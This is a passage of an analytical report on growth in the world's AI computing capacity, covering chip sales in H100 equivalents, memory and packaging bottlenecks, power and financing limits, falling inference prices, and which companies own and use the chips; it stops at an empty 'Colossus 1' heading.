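The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's January count of more than 15 million H100e. By May, the figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI had Nvidia data only up to October 2025 for the earlier count. Manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September.

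Epoch AI's estimate of 12 to 16 million H100e in operation assumes a delay between the sale of a chip and its use. Epoch AI bases this delay on CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. By late 2025 CoreWeave had cut this to weeks, but the full delay can be longer because Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, well before a cloud company gets them.

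A constant delay between selling chips and running them lowers the number of running chips but not its growth rate, while a lengthening delay also slows growth. If the stock of chips sold grows 2.5-fold in a year while the delay increases from one quarter to two, the running stock only doubles. Late data centres can therefore hold back AI use even in a year of record chip sales.

### Why the published growth rates differ

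Epoch AI has long estimated, from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In its newer estimate, dated 29 October 2026, quarterly additions to that capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100 chips, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The two estimates agree fairly well. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth amount to 37.5-fold growth over three years, an average of about 3.3-fold a year. The older figure is a fair average of the past, but it overstates the recent pace.

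The sales table also shows the 2023 surge. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google together shipped about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 and about 690,000 in the first quarter of 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from the H100, whose shipments grew almost tenfold.

Growth in additions is not the same as growth in the stock. The stock grows each year by a factor of

1 + (chips added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

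If additions grow by the same factor every year, the stock's annual growth approaches that factor, because recent additions soon outweigh all earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were added that year. The table extends these figures, with additions growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Added (million H100e) | Total sold by year's end | Growth of the total |
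|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |

The rows after 2025 are extrapolated, but the first has some support. In a *Data Insights* entry of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year.

Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance. It may also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips, however, are growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the combined computing power of those shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.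 That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.7 million H100e.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development published in 2025, predicted slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. It calculated this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold gain in the number of chips produced. The extrapolation in the table starts from a lower base but reaches 137 million by the same date.

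### Arithmetic and memory bandwidth

H100e figures leave out memory bandwidth. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which counts chips shipped rather than installed, gives a 90% interval of 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year for bandwidth growth.

Serving AI requests takes both memory bandwidth and arithmetic, and whichever grows more slowly eventually limits capacity. Bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, so bandwidth gains on arithmetic by about 20% a year. Suppose that a certain kind of request takes the chips twice as long for moving data as for arithmetic. Capacity to serve it grows 4.1-fold a year at first, because memory is the bottleneck. After nearly four years the two times are equal. From then on arithmetic is the bottleneck, and capacity grows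 3.4-fold a year. For requests already limited by arithmetic, capacity grows at the lower rate from the start.

Epoch AI modelled short and long requests separately and found little difference, so it uses 3.4-fold for all requests. This figure assumes that the model and the request length stay the same.

The newer sales data suggest that 3.4-fold a year is too high as a long-run growth rate. If arithmetic capacity now grows only 2.6-fold a year and remains the slower-growing factor, growth in inference capacity should eventually slow to 2.6-fold as well. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents' workloads comes from an index that, according to Epoch AI, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A range of 2.5- to 3.4-fold a year may therefore be too low for agents for now, but it is more defensible for a projection over several years.

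### Wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that AI chip production has three main bottlenecks, all in short supply since 2023: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Logic dies do the arithmetic and come from silicon wafers that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC processes on its most advanced production lines. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows.

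Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. The remaining dies go into products such as phones and ordinary computers. Even if TSMC never built another advanced production line, AI chip designers could in principle increase their supply of logic dies eightfold by outbidding all other buyers. At the 1.65-fold annual growth in chip numbers that AI 2027 assumed, they would reach that limit in about four years. Buying the whole supply of packaging and memory would add at most another 11%. More AI chips therefore require new packaging lines and memory factories almost at once, and new wafer capacity somewhat later.

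Epoch AI compared the designers' use of each component with its supply and found that packaging was the tightest of the three components in late 2024 and early 2025. Since then, memory has become the larger concern for buyers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Higher memory prices and more memory per chip would both raise memory's share, so the increase alone doesn't measure a shortage. A delay in memory production would still be serious, because a designer that has every die it ordered can't ship finished chips until the memory arrives.

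A shortage of one component also limits how much extra spending can increase chip production in the short term. If memory makers can supply only enough HBM for 10 million chips in a year, a buyer who pays double gets a larger share of those chips, but the extra spending raises prices and not output until new factories open.

### Buildings and electricity

Developers have taken the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks the sites through satellite images and permits. A company short of data centres can't build more within a single generation of chips, but sites begun in 2025 can open in time for chips sold in 2026 and 2027.

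Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. SpaceX has been aiming for the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

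OpenAI's disclosures indicate how much power is needed for growth on this scale. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power per H100e therefore fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1 in two years, which means efficiency improved by about a third a year.

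If that improvement continues, the 33 million H100e in the table for 2026 would need about 28 gigawatts, and the 83 million for 2027 would need more than 50. Epoch AI said in July 2026 that AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. At 2.5-fold annual growth in computing, AI data centres would therefore need to add roughly as much power each year as they were already using.

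By the same calculation, total power demand would pass 150 gigawatts during 2028. But the consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand from data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information. If McKinsey is right, either chip efficiency will have to improve much faster or growth will have to fall below 2.5-fold within two years.

Finding electricity partly means finding sites that already have it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases data centres for Anthropic, spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites in several power markets. The local developers already had the things that take longest to get, such as a large grid connection, finished connection work and permits. Working with several developers allowed construction to proceed in parallel, but it also used up sites that were ready,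 so later projects will have to wait for new connections to be built.

### How far money can take it

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI also calculates that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of the country's GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

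Computing power grows faster than spending because chips improve. Hyperscalers have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI found that between 2023 and 2025 a dollar bought about 49% more computing power each year, after adjusting for inflation. At those rates, the amount of computing power added would grow about 2.5-fold each year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches recent growth. If computing power per dollar improved at its longer-run rate of about 30% a year, the same growth in spending would raise additions only 2.2-fold each year.

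The case for a slowdown rests on how much continued growth would cost. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, 2.5-fold annual growth would require spending to rise by 70% a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $4.9 trillion in 2030. That is between 4% and 5% of current world economic output. Epoch AI concludes that the fourfold pace OpenAI kept up through 2025 could continue only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

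In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. A write-up of a panel by The Information, with executives of the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Cloud companies like these three have much smaller profits than Google or Microsoft and depend more on lenders, so a shortage of capital would affect them first.

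However, lenders have so far provided the money. Epoch AI examined Anthropic, which announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026, nearly $50 billion of debt backed the plan.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google TPUs that need more than a gigawatt of power. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

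The other $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres, and Google supports the rent in a similar way. Per gigawatt, the debt is about $11 billion for the buildings and about $34 billion for the chips, which together come close to Huang's upper figure.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. An AI company doesn't need the cash for its chips if its promise of future payments is credible enough to back a loan. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone say the chip deal is the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion.

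The Anthropic deals are good evidence that money was available in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence that it will be available in later years. Broadcom and Google are guaranteeing purchases of products they profit from. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's income, the resale value of its chips and the guarantors' chip sales would fall at the same time, so the guarantee would lose value just when lenders needed it. Borrowing had also become more expensive by November.

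The stock would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips improved by 30% a year, the total in the table would grow 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029. Worn-out chips would make little difference at first. AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, but even if every chip sold before 2026 were out of use by the end of 2029, the total would be only about 9% lower.

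### From 7 million digital workers to a billion

In October 2025 OpenAI had enough computing for an estimated 7 million digital workers, on tasks its models could already do. The number of years until the same calculation gives a billion is

t = ln(1,000 ÷ 7) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth of capacity. With g = 3.4 the answer is about 4.1 years, or late 2029. With g = 2.5 it is 5.4 years, in early 2031, and with g = 1.5 it is 12.2 years, around the end of 2037.

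The answer depends heavily on the starting figure too, so the table also includes both ends of its 90% interval:

| Digital workers in October 2025 | Years to 1 billion at 3.4× | At 2.5× | At 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| 7 million | 4.1 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| 300 million | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

The calculation assumes that model size, request length, the tokens needed for a day's work and the share of chips running inference stay constant, and that software does not improve. Larger models or longer contexts would delay the date, and better software would bring it forward. The calculation also holds OpenAI's share of the world's computing fixed, although its computing has recently grown faster than everyone else's. The wait is shorter for the world as a whole. Starting from 40 million digital workers, which is within the range that Milkweed's rate implies for all chips,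 the wait is 2.6 years at 3.4-fold growth a year, 3.5 years at 2.5-fold and 7.9 years at 1.5-fold.

For OpenAI's 7 million, 3.4-fold and 2.5-fold growth lead to about the same yearly spending, since both end with the same amount of computing. If chips keep improving by 49% a year and the world spends $1 trillion in 2027, yearly spending has to reach about $5 trillion, in 2029 at the faster rate or in 2030 at the slower one. At 1.5-fold growth, spending hardly has to rise.

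## How output grows without new chips

The dates for reaching a billion digital workers are based on the assumption that a chip does the same amount of work every year. But better software and smaller models raise the output of existing chips, although longer tasks use up much of the gain. Companies can also move chips from training to inference at short notice.

### The missing factor of three

Tokens processed have grown about tenfold a year and hardware capacity only 3.4-fold. Gains such as better software and fuller use of the chips must supply the rest, a factor of

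10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9

These gains multiply, so each can be modest. For example, if the inference share rose from 40% to 50% and utilisation rose by 30%, output would grow 1.6-fold. Software and smaller models would then need to provide only a further 1.8-fold increase. No provider has published the real breakdown.

The result also depends on the hardware figure. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' workloads grew much faster, which would leave a factor of only 2.2. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the estimate, gives its 90% interval as 4.2 to 5.1.

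Part of the missing factor probably comes from the way people count tokens. A token of repeated input that the provider takes from a cache counts as much as a token of output, although it takes far less chip time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens that coding agents used on software tasks, and their cost at Kimi K3's list prices:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
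|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 90–94% | 27–38% |
| Fresh input | 3–7% | 12–20% |
| Output | 2.5–3.6% | 50–54% |

These shares imply that a cached token costs about a tenth as much as a fresh input token and a fiftieth as much as an output token. The average token in an agent's session therefore costs less than a quarter as much as the average token in a chat with 8,000 fresh input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

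Suppose a provider starts with only such chats and all its new traffic comes from agents. When its token count has grown tenfold, its traffic costs only 2.6 to 3.1 times as much at constant prices. Hardware growth of 3.4-fold would cover that without any gain in efficiency. The real mix is less extreme, since many of Google's tokens come from search, and prices are only a rough guide to chip time. Even so, processing ten times as many tokens clearly doesn't have to take ten times the work.

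### What software can save

Sparse models such as Kimi K2.6 save arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size would use all of its parameters and need about 31 times as much arithmetic outside attention. The saving is smaller between models of equal quality, because a dense model of the same size would probably be more capable. The sparse model needs as much memory as the dense one to hold its parameters.

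*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense open-weight models. Many of the models that gave the best performance for the money at moderate and high cost were sparse, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest levels of performance. Some of the sparse models' advantage may be due to their newer release dates.

Lower precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At eight bits instead of four, Kimi K2.6 would need twice as much memory, and Epoch AI's idealised GB200 rack would produce only about half as much text for 100 users. With a full batch, arithmetic limits output, so the gain depends on whether the chip can do 4-bit arithmetic. A GB200 can, but an H100 has to use eight bits. Too much rounding makes a model less accurate, so a developer that has gone from sixteen bits to four can't expect to repeat the fourfold saving in memory.

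Caching matters most for agents. If every cached token had been billed at the full input price, the agents' runs in the coding tests would have cost 3.4 to 4.4 times as much. To get this saving, a provider has to send each conversation to a machine that holds its cache, or move the cache between machines. SemiAnalysis therefore considers serving agents a problem of coordinating the whole system, in which chip speed is only one factor.

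In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a more capable one. If the small model has a tenth of the active parameters, it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, again leaving out attention. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than usual. Both methods use more computing in training so that inference needs less. Epoch AI estimates that ten times as much training computing can cut inference computing roughly tenfold at the same performance, though the ratio is very uncertain and the tradeoff works only over a few orders of magnitude.

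Switching to a smaller model can raise output more than any change in serving software. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Li and Bye's upper bound rises from 171 million agents on the most capable models to nearly 2 billion on cheap ones. That is almost twelve times as many agents on the same chips, though each agent can do less.

The savings don't all multiply, because several of them relieve the same bottleneck. For example, lower precision saves little time reading parameters if a large batch has already spread that time over hundreds of users.

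Existing chips could still produce more, however. When Epoch AI checked its index of agent capacity against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also assumed 5% to 30% utilisation for OpenAI's chips, which leaves room for improvement, although part of the loss is time that the arithmetic units spend waiting for data.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

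Outsiders can't see how much computing a commercial model uses, so researchers usually study prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) estimates that the price fell roughly 725-fold.

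This example is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Over a full year, those rates amount to a 75-fold drop at first and a less than fivefold drop later.

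Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They combined benchmark results with token prices archived from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark changed at a constant score. Among models that offered the best performance for their price at the time, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Further progress may therefore reduce the cost of simple requests, which small models have handled for years, by less than the averages suggest.

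The evidence for software work is much weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 4.7-fold per year, but the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to an increase.

In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute finds a far slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale give declines of 29% to 59% a year. The entire decline came in 2025, and the price was roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026. The flat price would fit the shortage of chips, though Zhu doesn't test this explanation.

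Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Zhu tracks the average price across models on sale, while Roodman tracks the cheapest model at each level. A customer who switches whenever a cheaper model appears saves more than the average customer. Roodman also measures the price of a whole question, so a model that needs fewer tokens lowers the measured price, whereas Zhu's main index measures the price per token.

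### Why price is an imperfect measure of efficiency

Only some of these price declines mean that a fixed number of chips can do more. If a new chip costs less for the same computing power, tokens become cheaper to produce, but existing chips don't produce more of them. A company can also cut prices by accepting a lower profit margin, which doesn't raise output per chip either.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked at open-weight models because many companies can sell access to the same one, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. The cost of running a benchmark on the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year. They divided this by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware and attribute the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, a broad category that includes distillation, sparse models and better training data.

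Gundlach and colleagues slightly overcorrect for hardware. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which they treat as a 30% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives a gain of about 3.6-fold. The choice of models affects the estimate more. Among all open-weight models with GPQA Diamond results, including those that were poor value, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year before any correction for hardware.

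A threefold gain is weak evidence that software explains the missing factor of 2.9, even though the two numbers are close. Gundlach and colleagues held performance constant, while the token counts include use by customers who kept moving to more capable models.

Prices also change for reasons that have little to do with computing. A company can charge more for a new capability while nobody else offers it, and the price falls once competitors catch up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Developers may also tune cheap models to do well on popular benchmarks, which lowers the measured price of a score without making other work cheaper. List prices, on the other hand, may overstate what large customers pay, because some get discounts.

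### More tokens for each task

The best available AI performance is getting more expensive, even as the cost of matching earlier models falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though this range rests on only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark. In their example, computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the cost of the best score rises tenfold. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

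Higher spending also accounts for a lot of apparent progress. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software.

Longer reasoning can waste computation, but it also helps models do new tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Epoch AI, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that this training makes new tasks possible largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks often require more steps, and more training doesn't seem to let the model do many more of them in each pass.

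Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a model can use many more tokens on a long task and still be cheap compared with a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the longest tasks that AI can complete more than half the time while staying under a cost cap, using caps from a quarter to a thirty-second of what a person would cost. AI completes long tasks less often than short ones, but the long tasks it completes are more likely to stay under the cap.

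It is still unclear whether a typical completed task has become cheaper. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew the per-task result he had reported in the first version of his paper because the data did not establish it. One of his revised estimates has the price rising and another has it falling, and all the intervals include zero change. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest prices, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold decline.

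### The rebound effect

People also use more AI when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect, and it can be strong enough that using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it.

The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, the price falls by the same factor and use grows by g^ε, where ε measures the response. The chip time needed then changes by a factor of

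g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency triples and ε is 0.5, use grows 1.7-fold and providers need 42% less chip time. If ε is 1, they need the same amount as before. If ε is 1.5, use would grow 5.2-fold and providers would need 1.7 times as much chip time.

When the chips are already running at capacity, AI use can only triple, not grow 5.2-fold, because the chips can't produce more than that. With ε at 1.5, the price has to fall by only about half to attract enough customers to use all of that output. Efficiency gains therefore raise the maximum amount of AI use even when they don't help end a shortage.

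There is no good estimate of ε for AI. The number of tokens processed grew about tenfold a year while prices fell, but models also improved, which would have raised demand even at unchanged prices.

AI use may also grow unevenly as prices fall. Once AI becomes cheaper than a person at something it does well, companies may hand over a whole category of work at once. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer's time. Epoch AI also describes an effect that reduces the need for computing, as better small models take over work that used to need large ones.

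### Moving chips from training to users

The fastest way to raise output for users is to stop using chips for something else. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used about 44% of them for inference, with the rest going to training and experiments. If OpenAI had moved all of them to inference, its output would have risen by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2.3

That is more than many data centres gain from a new generation of buildings and power connections, and it takes no construction. Some of the chips would be easy to reassign, because reinforcement learning already uses them to generate large amounts of text. Others may be in the wrong place or have too little memory to serve large models efficiently. The full gain also requires enough demand to keep all the chips busy.

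A pause in training could therefore raise the limit on total AI use. It would slow the development of more capable models, but a company that used its training chips to run its existing models could serve far more users. A pause meant to slow AI's effect on the economy might first speed up the use of existing systems.

The advantage would shrink over time, because training also makes later inference more efficient. In Epoch AI's simple model, output is proportional to inference computing multiplied by training computing, at least within a limited range, so doubling both quadruples output. If research would otherwise have tripled output per chip every year, a company that stopped it would lose the whole 2.3-fold gain after about nine months. It would lose the gain more slowly if it could adopt improvements made elsewhere, or if its engineers kept improving the serving software, which takes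 far fewer chips than training a new model.

The inference share also matters for the world total. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but assumes that all of it runs inference. Including the other chips and applying OpenAI's share to all of them changes the total by a factor of

0.44 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1.1

The two corrections nearly cancel, and the estimate becomes 22 billion.

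However, OpenAI may not be typical. It serves about a billion people, and a developer with few customers may use a much larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI also estimated in May 2026 that the leading AI companies used less than half of the world's AI computing. Other owners use AI chips for tasks such as choosing advertisements, which is inference but produces no text. If 30% of the world's AI computing were used to run language models, the combined correction would be 0.75, and at 60% it would be 1.5.

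The split of computing capacity between training and serving users can also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the stock of chips. If training runs keep growing at that pace, they will eventually leave less of the stock for users.

Adding the omitted chips in proportion to their peak computing power also overstates their capacity for agent work. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for agents but only half of its peak computing power, so they provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of computing power as the other chips. If the same ratio held at the end of 2025, including the other chips would multiply the total by about 1.6 instead of 2.5. With a 44% inference share, the world's capacity for agents would then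 be about 30% below Epoch AI's figure.

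## Who owns, runs and uses the computing

Often one company owns a chip and another decides whether it trains a model or serves users. The fourth premise of the capacity argument, that a few organizations control the chips, can therefore hold for the companies that make or own chips but not for those that use them.

### Makers and designers

Manufacturing is the most concentrated stage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes about 92% of the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply about 88% of high-bandwidth memory, according to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). The site is anonymous and its percentages are rough, but nobody seriously disputes that ASML and TSMC dominate their markets.

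Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 65.5% of the total for the five designers in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share of all AI chips sold by then was about the same, at over 13 million of roughly 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

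Nvidia can choose who gets its next racks, but it has little control over what runs on those it has already sold. Google and Amazon have so far kept most of the chips they design and rented out time on them. Google accounts for a smaller share of shipments than Nvidia, but it has more lasting control over the chips it keeps than Nvidia has over the chips it sells.

### Owners

The share of the world's AI computing power held by the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Google has about 25%, three quarters of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* Meta has about 10%. Oracle bought 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025 and a smaller share before that, so it probably has no more than 5% of the world total. That leaves around 56% for Google, Microsoft and Amazon,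 which are also the three largest cloud companies.

There is no public register of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates who owns Nvidia's:

1. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.
2. Analysts' estimates divide this revenue among the companies. For 2024 they put Microsoft at about 21% of the total, Meta at 11%, and Amazon and Google at 8% each.
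3. Epoch AI compares the results with each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom.
4. It then converts revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay less per chip, so they get more chips for each dollar than the average buyer does.

If hyperscalers buy a share h of the chips at a discount d, the last correction is a factor of

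(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending would suggest.

Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's. This is the main reason the five companies have 71% of all AI computing power but only about 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips. An earlier edition of the data put their share of the total at about two thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Their share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, though both editions show a similar increase.

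The estimate counts chips sold rather than chips running, and it doesn't show which country they are in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also defines ownership loosely, crediting a technology company with some data centres that outside investors partly own. This loose definition will matter more as companies finance chips in new ways. In Anthropic's $34.5 billion TPU deal, for example, neither Anthropic nor Google owns the chips.

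CoreWeave is the largest known owner outside the five hyperscalers, with about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips that did not yet have power. SpaceX had about 550,000 in its two Memphis data centres, and Tesla reported 120,000 for training. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of the remaining Nvidia chips. Some of these companies have the backing of non-US governments that want their own computing capacity.

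### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so they hardly appear in the ownership figures. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column below gives each estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
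|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38–51% |

These figures fit Epoch AI's estimates from May that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI computing and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. Epoch also thought then that all five developers together probably used less than half. By the newer estimates, their combined share was less than half if 16 million H100e were running, but slightly more than half if only 12 million were.

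Use of AI computing is less concentrated than ownership. Three companies probably own more than half of the world's AI computing, while the five developers with access to the most computing together use at most about half.

Much of the remaining AI computing goes to activities that few people would call using AI, such as scrolling through Instagram. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see, took up about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Many of these systems are now large models built on the same architecture as chatbots.

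Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business. That half includes use by companies that run Google's Gemini models and by customers that rent the chips for other purposes. Smaller developers, services that run open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics also use some of the world's chips, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

It isn't always clear which chips to count as part of an AI company's computing. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that may amount to another 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out because OpenAI can't move them to research and has received no share of the revenue since April 2026. It counts the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude for their customers, because Anthropic pays for the chips and records all the revenue. Those chips made up about 10% of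 Anthropic's computing in 2025.

### Colossus 1

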